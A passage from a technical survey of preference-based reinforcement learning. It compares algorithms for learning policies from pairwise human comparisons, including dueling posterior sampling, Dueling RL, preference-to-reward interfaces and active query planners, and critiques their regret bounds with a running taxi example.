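3. For each pair of actions, test whether the roll-outs after one are reliably better than those after the other. If they are, store the result as a training example. If not, store nothing for that pair.
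4. Train a classifier for each pair of actions to predict the better one from the state. The new policy lets all the classifiers vote and takes the action with the most weighted votes.
5. Repeat the process with the new policy until it stops changing or reaches a set number of rounds.

This method requires a simulator that can start in any sampled state. It can handle infinitely many states but only a small number of actions, since 17 actions already require 136 classifiers.

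Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems with continuous states. In one, a cart has to balance an upright pole for 100 seconds. In the other, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley in fewer than 75 steps. They ran versions with 3, 5, 9 or 17 levels of force and added noise to each action. They compared the method with an older form of approximate policy iteration, which learns from a sample state only if one action is significantly better than all the others.

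That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of actions grows. On the pole task, the older method could use 59% of the sample states with three actions, but only 27% with nine. The preference-based method could use 74% with three actions and 78% with nine, because it needs only one clear difference between two actions. On the car task, the older method's share of usable states fell from 32% to 15%, while the preference-based method's share rose from 45% to 54%. With more actions, the older method also found adequate policies less often, whereas the preference-based method's best success rate stayed roughly constant.

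The experiment shows that pairwise examples make better use of roll-outs, but it provides little evidence about human judges. Fürnkranz and colleagues derived the preferences from average numerical returns to compare the two methods. In the largest setting, 200 sample states, 17 actions and 200 roll-outs per action produce 680,000 roll-outs in each round, far more than a person could judge. Comparing just two randomly chosen actions per state also worked, but needed more simulated steps to reach the same success rate.

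Their other case study had no numerical reward. It simulated six months of chemotherapy, with four possible doses each month and two quantities to keep low, the size of the tumour and the toxicity of the treatment. An earlier study of the same model had needed four thresholds and eight scores to define a reward, including −60 for the patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced these numbers with a rule:

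- Survival is better than death, and two deaths are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both treatments, one is at least as good as the other only if its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both no higher.

Each pair of doses was compared on ten pairs of roll-outs, and a preference was stored only if one dose won significantly more often, for which seven wins out of ten were not enough.

On 200 new simulated patients, no random mixture of the four constant doses could beat the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin. However, the study compared it only with the four constant doses and a policy that picked doses at random, not with the reward-based method whose arbitrary numbers had motivated the study. The rule also does not specify how much extra toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, so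 the learned policy's balance between the two depends partly on the sample states and the voting.

Like other methods based on win rates, a test that counts wins favours "Safe" in the two-action example. Comparing average returns would select "Risky", but it requires the numerical returns that the method was meant to avoid.

Fürnkranz and colleagues left open when preferences between actions in single states are enough to reconstruct the best overall policy. They also lacked an equivalent of the Bellman update for preferences. Value iteration can use a state's value to update every state that leads to it, but a preference for one action over another cannot be passed back in this way, so their method has to run new roll-outs from each sample state.

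### Scores that are not sums over steps

Value iteration also depends on the return being a sum. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, drop this requirement. They give each trajectory a score

$$s(\tau) = w^* \cdot \phi(\tau)$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists $d$ known features of the whole trajectory and $w^*$ contains their unknown weights. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with this score in place of the return. The features can include the number of speed bumps, which adds up over steps, and whether the taxi passed the station twice, which does not.

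With such a score, the best turn can depend on the route so far. Suppose the taxi is at a junction next to the station, and the shortest way to the office goes past the station. The taxi should go that way if it has not yet passed the station, but a detour may be better if it has. A policy that depends only on the present junction has to make the same choice in both cases, so the best policy may have to be history-dependent, meaning that it also depends on earlier states and actions.

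Sometimes a small addition to the state solves the problem. If the state also records whether the taxi has already passed the station, the 20 junctions become 40 states, the penalty for a second visit can be assigned to a single step, and value iteration works again. In general, though, a score may depend on the entire order of events, and then the state has to contain the whole history.

The number of policies then becomes enormous. For example, a trip might have ten steps, a fixed start, two actions at every step and two possible results of each action. A policy that depends only on the current state and the step number involves at most 19 choices, so there are about half a million such policies. A history-dependent policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 histories, which gives about $10^{308}$ policies. One can still work backwards through the histories for a known set of weights,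 but a trip of 30 steps has more than $10^{18}$ possible trajectories.

### Running the two most informative policies

Pacchiano and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting that learns the weights $w^*$ while keeping regret low. It uses the transition model to compute the average features of each policy, $\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\phi(\tau)]$. The value of a policy is $w^* \cdot \phi(\pi)$, so only the weights remain unknown.

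At the start of round $t$, the learner estimates the weights from all earlier comparisons by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If the estimated weight vector is longer than a known limit $W$, the learner replaces it with the best-fitting vector within that limit. The result is $w_t$.

The learner also keeps track of which differences between policies it has already tested. If it ran policies $\pi^1_\ell$ and $\pi^2_\ell$ in round $\ell$, let $x_\ell = \phi(\pi^1_\ell) - \phi(\pi^2_\ell)$. These differences form the matrix

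$$\bar V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\ell<t} x_\ell x_\ell^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty in the regression, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on how decisive the judge can be. The uncertainty about a difference $x$ is $\|x\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \bar V_t^{-1} x}$. It is small if earlier pairs differed strongly in the same direction, and large if they hardly differed in it.

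The learner then keeps every policy that might still be the best. Policy $\pi$ stays if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

$$(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')) \cdot w_t + \gamma_t \, \|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \ge 0$$

The first term is the estimated lead of $\pi$ over $\pi'$. The second is an allowance for error, scaled by the multiplier $\gamma_t$. A policy is eliminated only when another policy's estimated lead over it exceeds this allowance.

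From the remaining policies, the learner picks the two whose average features differ most in uncertain directions, as measured by $\|\phi(\pi^1) - \phi(\pi^2)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$. It runs each once, asks which trajectory is better and adds the answer to its data.

In the two-action example, the learner first runs "Safe" against "Risky". Each round has a regret of 1.8 − (1.8 + 1.5)/2 = 0.15. Once the estimated lead of "Risky" exceeds the allowance, the learner eliminates "Safe". From then on, it runs "Risky" against itself, which provides no new information but has no regret. An algorithm that looked for the pair with the largest difference in score would settle on running the best policy against the worst, and its regret would grow by the same amount in every round.

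### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 1 of Pacchiano and colleagues assumes that the transition model, the features and the distribution of starting states are known, and that judgements follow the logistic model exactly. It also assumes known limits on the length of the weight vector, $\|w^*\| \le W$, and on the features of every trajectory, $\|\phi(\tau)\| \le B$. If $\delta \le 1/e$ and $\lambda \ge B/\kappa$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

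$$(4\kappa\beta_T + 2\alpha_T)\sqrt{2Td \log\left(1 + \frac{TB}{\kappa d}\right)}$$

The term $\beta_T$ accounts for the regression error, and $\alpha_T$ accounts for the gap between a policy's average features and those of the single trajectory that the judge sees. Both grow slowly with $T$, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. The proof as written requires a somewhat larger multiplier and failure probability than the theorem states, but this does not affect the rate.

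According to the text after the theorem, the bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. The abstract gives the bound as $SHd\log(T/\delta)\sqrt{T}$, where $S$ is the limit on the length of the weight vector, not the number of states, as it commonly is. The 2021 version of *Dueling RL* uses $S$ for this limit throughout, while the 2023 version renames it $W$ in the text but keeps $S$ in the abstract. The bound concerns the number of comparisons, though, and the learner still needs the states to compute $\phi(\pi)$.

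A more serious omission from the abstract is $\kappa$, which it treats as a constant. $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(w \cdot x)$ within the limits $W$ and $B$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. When the judge is almost certain, the slope is close to zero, so a comparison reveals little about the size of the difference in scores. The reciprocal slope grows exponentially with this difference, from about 5 for a difference of 1 to about 405 for a difference of 6, which is the difference between the open crossing and the wait. If features add up over steps, $B$ can grow with the length of the episode, and $\kappa$ can then grow exponentially with it.

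The constants also make the bound useless for small problems. If each of the three outcomes in the two-action example has its own feature, then $d = 3$ and $B = 1$. With $W$ set to the length of the weight vector (1.5, 6, 0) and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for 10,000 rounds is nearly 6 million. Running "Safe" against "Risky" in every round would give a total regret of only 1,500.

The algorithm is also hard to compute, because it has to compare every policy with every other and then find the most uncertain pair. Value iteration can find the policy with the highest average score, but the uncertainty of a pair is not a sum over steps, even if the features are. A direct search over the 3.5 billion deterministic policies for 20 junctions would examine about $6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs in every round, and including history-dependent policies would make the search far longer.

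## What changes when the transitions of a finite environment must be learned?

Without a table of transition probabilities, the learner has to find out both where its actions lead and which results the passenger prefers. This is the double exploration problem. The learner learns the transitions from environment steps and the preferences from comparisons, so extra steps cannot make up for too few comparisons, or the reverse.

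In the two-action example, "Risky" is worth 6 times the probability that the crossing is open, and "Safe" is worth 1.5. "Risky" is therefore better only if that probability exceeds 0.25. The true value is 0.3, and after $n$ trips over the crossing the learner's estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/n}$. For the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, it needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.21}{0.05^2} = 336$$

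or about 340 trips, however many comparisons it buys. Once it has recorded one trip of each kind, the passenger can compare them a thousand times and so reveal the returns, but her answers contain nothing about how often the crossing is open. Ten thousand trips without a judgement have the opposite defect.

The two searches also interfere with each other. If a few early judgements against "Risky" lead the learner to stop choosing it, the learner also stops learning about the crossing.

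### Acting on a random guess

One way to keep both searches going is to act on a random but plausible guess about the environment. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this old idea into an algorithm for comparisons:

1. For each state and action, keep a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, based on counts of the next states observed so far. Keep another distribution over the rewards.
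2. Draw one transition model and one set of rewards, and compute the best policy for them by value iteration.
3. Draw again, independently, to get a second policy.
4. Run each policy once and ask which trajectory is better.
5. Update both distributions and return to step 2.

Suppose the learner starts by treating every probability that the crossing is open as equally likely, then finds it open on 3 of 10 trips. About 71% of its draws will then exceed 0.25, and these will lead it to choose "Risky" if its estimates of the returns are correct. If it finds the crossing open on 102 of 340 trips, the share rises to about 98%. Exploration therefore decreases as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

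The rewards are harder to update because a judgement concerns a whole trip. Let $x_i$ count how often the second trajectory visits each state-action pair, minus the same count for the first, and let $y_i$ be ½ if the judge prefers the second and −½ otherwise. The estimate is a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large rewards:

$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

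The learner draws rewards from a normal distribution centred on $\hat r$, with a spread proportional to $M^{-1}$. The draws therefore vary most for rewards that past comparisons have left uncertain.

This regression assumes that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in returns. When transitions are stochastic, the option with the higher expected return is therefore preferred more often on average. The largest difference in the example is 6, so the slope can be at most 1/12. At that slope, "Risky" beats "Safe" with probability 0.5 + 0.3/12 = 52.5%, compared with 42% under the Bradley–Terry model. But the linear model also requires a judge who is very unreliable about small differences.

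Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret after $T$ steps grows asymptotically as $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$. Their proof bounds the ratio of a round's squared regret to the information gained about the best policy. This bound holds from the first round if the learner knows the transitions, but if it has to learn them, the proof shows only that the sampled models eventually converge. It doesn't establish how long that takes, and Xu and colleagues point out that the time could be exponential in the length of the episode. Novoseller and colleagues expected transitions to be easier to learn than rewards in practice, since the learner observes every transition but gets only one preference per pair of trajectories.

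They tested the algorithm 100 times in each of three simulated settings, with judges of varying reliability: a six-state river with a small reward close by and a large one upstream, random environments with ten states and five actions, and the car in the valley, with its positions and speeds divided into a 10 × 10 grid. It clearly outperformed an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz, which estimates the value of actions from preferences and sometimes acts at random to explore. It also performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the numerical rewards. In the river, most versions did better with a somewhat noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one, because near-perfect judgements made it harder to move on from the small reward.

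### Choosing actions without a reward

A learner can also do without a reward function and settle each state by direct contest. Xu and colleagues do this with a dueling bandit algorithm, a procedure that looks for the best of several options by deciding which two to compare next. Their Preference-based Policy Search needs a simulator that can start in any state:

1. Begin with the states at the last step of the episode. In each, hold duels among the available actions.
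2. To duel two actions, run the simulator from that state once with each, finish both runs with the actions already chosen for later steps, and ask the judge which run went better.
3. Store the winning action, and when every state at this step has one, move one step back.

The method is model-free because it stores no transition probabilities, and it does not fit a reward function. For episodes of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons and $H$ times as many simulator steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor $H^2$ appears because errors can add up over $H$ steps, so each state may contribute an error of at most $\varepsilon/H$.

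The learner needs many judgements here because it has to use them to average out chance. With the straight-line judge, it takes about 1,600 comparisons, each on two fresh runs, to distinguish a 52.5% win rate from 50% by two standard errors. A learner that had already worked out the returns would need 340 trips and no further judgements.

The guarantee requires that a policy with a higher value beats one with a lower value more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the gap in value. A straight-line judge satisfies this condition. A judge with a constant error rate below one half also satisfies it if transitions are deterministic. Xu and colleagues add that the condition holds under the Bradley–Terry model. This is true if the model describes contests between policies, but the condition can fail if it describes contests between trips, in which case the search would settle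 on "Safe". Dividing all the returns by six makes the passenger less decisive, so "Risky" wins 51% of the time and the condition holds again.

The bound also relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which the dueling bandit algorithm requires. If policies A, B and C are ordered from highest to lowest value, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

Without a simulator, the learner has to travel to a state before it can hold a duel there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search, from the same paper, handles one state at a time, again working backwards. To reach that state, it runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and 0 otherwise. Whenever the taxi arrives, it takes one of the two duelling actions and completes the trip using the actions already stored for later steps. Each pair of arrivals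 produces one comparison. States that are hard to reach get few duels, but this does little harm because the final policy will rarely visit them either.

The paper offers two versions. One stops the duels in a state once they reach a preset accuracy. The other uses every arrival in a state, which saves steps but needs more comparisons. It also needs a further condition, which limits how far A's advantage over C can exceed what A's advantage over B and B's over C imply. With 20 states, three actions, episodes of five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first version needs 15 million comparisons and 156 billion steps, and the second needs 60 million comparisons and 6 billion steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second version's saving in steps almost disappears, because the largest term in both step counts is then $S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$, for learning to reach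 the states.

In practice the method worked with far smaller budgets. Xu and colleagues compared it with Dueling Posterior Sampling and the Wirth and Fürnkranz method on a 4 × 4 grid and on random environments with 20 states, allowing between two and eight episodes per non-final state. Their method did better than both, and when the judge was nearly error-free, it almost always found the exact best policy on the grid. They measured the quality of the final policy, which their method was designed for, whereas the other two aim for low regret during learning.

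### Adding an allowance for unknown transitions

The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues for known transitions keeps every policy that might still be best, and runs the two whose average features differ most in untested directions. Without the transition model, it cannot compute those averages exactly. Their second version uses the observed frequencies instead and adds an allowance for each state and action:

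$$\xi(s,a) = \min\left(2\eta,\; 4\eta\sqrt{\frac{U}{N(s,a)}}\right)$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state, $\eta$ depends on the largest possible score, and $U$ grows with the length of the episode. Four times as many tries halve the allowance. Let $\hat B(\pi)$ be the total allowance that policy $\pi$ collects on an average trip in the estimated environment. In each round, the learner

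1. re-estimates the transition probabilities and the weights of the features;
2. eliminates a policy only if another's estimated lead over it exceeds the old allowance for uncertain weights plus $\hat B$ for both policies;
3. runs the two remaining policies with the largest sum of feature uncertainty, $2\hat B(\pi^1)$ and $2\hat B(\pi^2)$, and asks for a comparison.

Running "Risky" against itself was pointless when the learner knew the transition model. When the transitions must be learned, running this pair provides two more observations of the crossing, and the rule in step 3 can select it for that reason.

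After $T$ rounds, with $d$ features and $\kappa$ as before for the flattest part of the logistic curve, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$$

The first term comes from learning the preferences and resembles the known-model bound. The other two come from learning the transitions. They also grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so they never become negligible next to the first. The transition terms are much smaller in the paper's abstract than in the theorem. For 20 states, three actions, ten steps and five features, they come to about 300 $\sqrt{T}$ in the abstract and about 4,200 $\sqrt{T}$ in the theorem. The theorem is safer to cite because it is the result the proof is meant to establish. The algorithm for unknown transitions still requires the infeasible search over all pairs of policies.

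### Using an ordinary algorithm as it stands

Reinforcement learning from numerical rewards already has efficient algorithms for unknown finite environments. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to use them unchanged. They place an interface between the algorithm and the judge. It holds a set of reward functions that could still be true, and one fixed trajectory $\tau_0$ for reference. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface proceeds as follows:

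1. If it has answered for $\tau$ before, it repeats the answer.
2. If all the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise it asks the judge to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, and converts the observed frequency into a difference in reward by inverting the preference curve. It then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

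In the taxi example, there are only three different trips. The interface collects enough comparisons to place each one relative to the reference trip. After that, the ordinary algorithm can send the taxi over the crossing 340 or 340,000 times without needing another comparison. Wang and colleagues proved in general that learning from comparisons takes the same number of environment steps as learning from numerical rewards, provided the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate it has to be.

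The result for finite environments concerns judgements about single steps, each a state and an action. Learning takes about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the preference curve. The rewards of single steps differ by at most 1 here, so $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 for the logistic curve. If the judge compared whole trips whose returns differed by up to 10, it would be about 485 million.

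A more practical weakness is that step 3 treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. A passenger who has just said she prefers Monday's trip will probably say so again. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt about their extension to rankings, where one judge would have to rank many copies of the same two items independently, but it applies equally to repeated comparisons of a pair.

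They also have a method for circular preferences when the judge looks only at the final state. It runs two copies of a learning algorithm in separate copies of the environment. After each episode, the copy with the preferred final state receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. If both copies use an algorithm whose average regret vanishes even when an opponent chooses the rewards, their play approaches the von Neumann winner. The method needs no model of the judge, but like other win-rate methods it favours "Safe".

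### Exploring before asking anyone

The interface still needs the judge during learning, at unpredictable times. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm, REGIME, that collects all the trajectories before requesting any comparisons. It first explores until it has a transition model that is accurate for every policy it might consider. It then uses this model to select pairs of policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs each pair once. Judges compare the resulting trajectories in one batch. Finally, REGIME fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for that reward.

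Because the judges receive all the trajectories at once, many people can compare them in parallel, and the same trajectories can be reused for a passenger with different tastes. The number of comparisons does not depend on how complicated the transitions are. Wang and colleagues had objected to learning the reward first because collecting suitable trajectories is at least as hard as reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues accept that difficulty. Their learner must explore the roads to the harbour as carefully as the roads to the office, since it does not yet know where the passenger wants to go.

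The bound on the number of comparisons suits rewards with few features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the bound can reach the order of $\kappa^2H^5S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$. For 20 states, three actions, five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is over 60 billion comparisons even without the factor $\kappa^2$. Zhan and colleagues avoid the exponential growth of $\kappa$ in a variant where judges compare actions, a harder task for them.

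*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) follows the same order with a different kind of feedback. The learner first collects trajectories by seeking out what it has not yet seen, then asks a teacher about the reward in the region it has explored.

### Starting from a file of old comparisons

Many learners start with comparisons that somebody else collected. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sharpen the starting distributions over transitions and rewards, then runs the same online loop as Dueling Posterior Sampling. After $K$ rounds, the learner outputs the best policy for the most probable environment. It is judged only on the shortfall of this final policy, called simple regret.

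Two numbers describe the judge. The β of the Bradley–Terry model measures how decisively she chooses, and the second number measures how well she knows the true reward, since she may be decisive about the wrong thing. Exact updates are impractical under this model of the judge, so the working version of the algorithm approximates them. For every draw, it keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each stored one with probability 0.6, adds noise to the starting assumptions, and refits the transitions and rewards.

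Their bound on simple regret is of the order of $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of stored comparisons. This factor overstates how much the comparisons help, because it depends on their number and the quality of the judge, but not on the number of states or on which trips were compared. With 200 stored comparisons from a nearly perfect judge, it divides the bound by about 50 billion. Yet such a judge reveals little beyond the order of the returns, which is not enough to choose between "Safe" and "Risky".

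The experiments are more persuasive. In the river and car environments, simple regret fell when the stored dataset was larger and when the rater who labelled it was more decisive or better informed. The method also beat Dueling Posterior Sampling, which started from the same dataset, and the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, which cannot use stored data. Each result is based on five runs.

### Several imperfect judges

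If the number of comparisons limits learning, one can ask several people to compare each pair of trips. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how much this helps when these people are biased. In each of $K$ episodes, $M$ sources compare the learner's trip with one made by a fixed reference policy. Each source may deviate from the ideal preference probabilities by at most $\omega$ in total over all episodes.

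A learner that pools the answers as if they were unbiased can suffer regret of the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is still uncertain, which stops the bias from multiplying in this way. It then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the reference. Its regret is at most of the order of

$$d_T\sqrt{K/M} + \omega(d_T + Hd_P) + \sqrt{H^2d_P^3K}$$

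where $d_T$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of parameters that describe the reward and the transitions. The last term does not contain $M$. Twenty-five people can judge the same trip, but the taxi has still crossed the level crossing only once. The abstract gives the rate as $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, which omits this term.

The omission matters even in the two-action example, with $d_T = 3$, $d_P = 2$ and $H = 2$. Over 10,000 episodes, going from one source to 25 reduces the first term from 300 to 60, while the last term stays at about 570. Shi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$, so adding sources cannot remove a bias they may all share.

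### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. "ε-best" means that the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with high probability.

| Method | Assumption about judgements | Goal | Comparisons | Use of the environment | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling Posterior Sampling | Straight-line preference curve | Regret $S\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ steps, asymptotically | One per round | Two episodes per round | Value iteration twice per round |
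| Preference-based Policy Search | Better policies win more often; strong transitivity | ε-best | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ simulator steps | Efficient |
| Exploration and Policy Search, preset accuracy | As above | ε-best | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ steps | Efficient |
| Exploration and Policy Search, all arrivals used | As above, plus a limit on larger gaps | ε-best | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ steps | Efficient |
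| Pacchiano's algorithm, unknown model | Logistic, with $d$ trajectory features | Regret $\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ after $T$ rounds | One per round | Two episodes per round | Infeasible search over policy pairs |
| Preference-to-reward interface | Known curve with slope at least $\alpha$; single steps | ε-best | $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | Efficient |
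| REGIME, one feature per state and action | Logistic | ε-best | Up to $\kappa^2H^5S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Learning the transition model, plus two episodes per comparison | Hard search over policy pairs |
| Posterior sampling with stored comparisons | Logistic, judge of known quality | Simple regret $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, before the disputed factor | Stored file plus one per round | Two episodes per round | Practical by repeated refitting |
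| Several imperfect sources | Total deviation at most $\omega$ per source | Regret $d_T\sqrt{K/M} + \omega(d_T + Hd_P) + \sqrt{H^2d_P^3K}$ | $M$ per episode | One trip and one reference trip per episode | Needs a separate solver for the policy search |

Several entries cannot be compared directly. Xu and colleagues scale the problem so that the best policy's value is at most 1, while Wang and colleagues allow a reward of 1 at every step. On a ten-step task, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is therefore a tenth of the largest possible value in the first bound and a hundredth in the second. Xu and colleagues also count steps, while Wang and colleagues count episodes. The judges in Xu and colleagues' setting compare runs, while the interface's queries are about single steps.

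The guarantees for the two methods based on posterior sampling hold on average over environments drawn from their prior distributions, while the remaining bounds hold for every environment that meets their conditions. In Dueling Posterior Sampling, Novoseller and colleagues use $T$ for the number of single steps and add the shortfalls of the two policies, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues use $T$ for the number of rounds of two episodes and average the shortfalls.

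Shi and colleagues instead measure regret by the probability of beating the reference policy. If "Safe" is the reference and the passenger follows the Bradley–Terry model, "Safe" scores 50% and "Risky" 42%. A learner with no regret by this measure would always take the main road and lose 0.3 of return per trip.

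## How do planners use comparisons when continuous dynamics are known?

Value iteration stores one number per state, so it cannot run on states that vary continuously. Dividing the states into a grid makes their number finite, but it soon becomes too large. With ten levels for each quantity, three objects moving on a line, each with a position and a speed, need a grid of a million cells. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so it needs $10^{14}$ cells. An exception is when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and nothing limits the actions. The value function is then also quadratic, and a short matrix calculation gives the exact optimum.

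Most other planners search for one good trajectory from the current state instead of finding an action for every state, and they plan again when the state changes. If the dynamics are deterministic, a planner can score thousands of candidate trajectories with the learned reward before the machine moves.

### Graphs, trees and gradients

Wirth and colleagues describe a 2010 method by Zucker and others in which an expert compares states, a ranking SVM turns the comparisons into a score for each state, and anytime A* plans with the scores. The search treats grid cells as nodes and builds only the part of the graph it needs. A* always extends the partial path with the lowest sum of cost so far and an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. Anytime A* first inflates this estimate to find a rough path quickly, then reduces the inflation while time remains. After planning, the expert can add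 a preference about any state the planner encountered, and the method learns more about what she wants only if she does.

A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) needs no grid. The planner draws a random point, finds the nearest state already in the tree, takes a short step from there towards the point, and keeps the step if it causes no collision. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, taught two robots with seven-joint arms in this way. The planner samples several trajectories and ranks them by a learned score $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists features of trajectory $y$ in surroundings $x$. The user looks down the ranking and clicks on the first trajectory that is better than the top one. For example, she may choose a path that keeps a carton of eggs upright and close to the table. The learner then moves the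 weights towards the features of her choice:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\phi(x,\bar y) - \phi(x,y)]$$

Here $y$ is the robot's proposal, $\bar y$ is the better trajectory and $\alpha$ is a step size. If all the sampled trajectories are bad, clicking on one cannot help, so the user can also correct a trajectory by moving the arm at one point along it. In tests on 35 household and 16 grocery-checkout tasks, users needed only a few corrections. Jain and colleagues also proved that average regret falls at the same rate as for methods that learn from perfect demonstrations. The proof assumes that the robot proposes the trajectory with the highest current score, but an RRT supplies only the best of the trajectories it finds.

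Gradient-based trajectory optimisers, such as CHOMP and TrajOpt, start from a complete trajectory and adjust it in small steps that lower its cost. They scale well to robot arms with many joints, but can stop at a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, such as one that goes the wrong way round an obstacle.

| Planner | Required dynamics | Required reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
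| Anytime A* | Known moves between grid cells | A sum of non-negative costs | Best path on the grid, within a factor that shrinks with time |
| RRT | A simulator and a collision check | Any score for finished trajectories | Finds a feasible path eventually, with no limit on its cost |
| RRT*, a refinement of RRT | As for RRT, plus a way to connect nearby states | A sum of costs that change at a limited rate | Approaches the optimum as samples increase |
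| Gradient-based optimisation | Usually differentiable | Usually differentiable | Local optimum; global if the dynamics are linear and the cost convex |
| Repeated short-horizon planning | Predictions fast enough for every time step | Whatever the inner planner needs | None for the whole run in general, even if each plan is optimal |

### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) fit an objective function to comparisons by logistic regression and give it directly to an MPC controller to minimise. With linear dynamics and a convex objective, the controller can solve each short planning problem exactly. Krupa and colleagues point out that a general learned objective, such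 as a neural network, does not guarantee that the controlled system is stable.

One test of the method used three masses joined by springs, with forces on the outer two and a simulated judge. When the judge used a quadratic cost, which the learner could represent exactly, 1,000 comparisons brought the average cost to within 1.3% of that achieved using the judge's own formula. With 20 comparisons, the average cost was 36% above that benchmark, compared with 83% for controllers with random costs.

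The second judge preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner, and broke ties in favour of the smaller peak force. A cost learned from 20 comparisons predicted 90.6% of 500 test judgements, while random costs predicted 83.2%. But the masses took a median of 16 steps to settle under the learned cost, compared with 10 under the random ones. With 1,000 comparisons, the median fell to 8. Each learned cost also required more judgements than the 20 or 1,000 used for training, because Krupa and colleagues trained it from 20 starting points and kept the version that did best on the 500 test pairs.

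### One cycle of asking

None of these planners has to wait for somebody else to choose the comparisons. Since the dynamics are known, a planner can also design the two trajectories that a person sees. Dorsa Sadigh and others introduced such a method in 2017. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out its cycle. The score of trajectory $\xi$ is again a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, here such things as speed and distance from other cars, and the length of $w$ is at most 1. The learner keeps a probability distribution over $w$ and proceeds as follows:

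1. Draw many weight vectors from the distribution.
2. Search over a starting state, the movements of the other cars and two action sequences for the query that maximises
$$\min\left\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \mid w)]\right\}$$
3. Show trajectories A and B to the person and ask which is better.
4. Reduce the probability of weight vectors that disagree with the answer, and return to step 1.

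The search in step 2 varies the actions and runs them through the dynamics, so the car could drive both trajectories. The expression is the expected share of the distribution that the learner removes, whichever answer it gets. A gradient-based method searches for the maximum of this expression.

Suppose trajectory A is faster than trajectory B by one unit but leaves two units less space to the next car, and the person prefers A. With weights of 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for space, A scores 0.7 higher than B, so the learner leaves the probability of those weights unchanged. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, A scores 1.7 lower. If the person never erred, the learner could rule these weights out. To allow for errors, it multiplies their probability by $e^{-1.7}$, or about 0.18.

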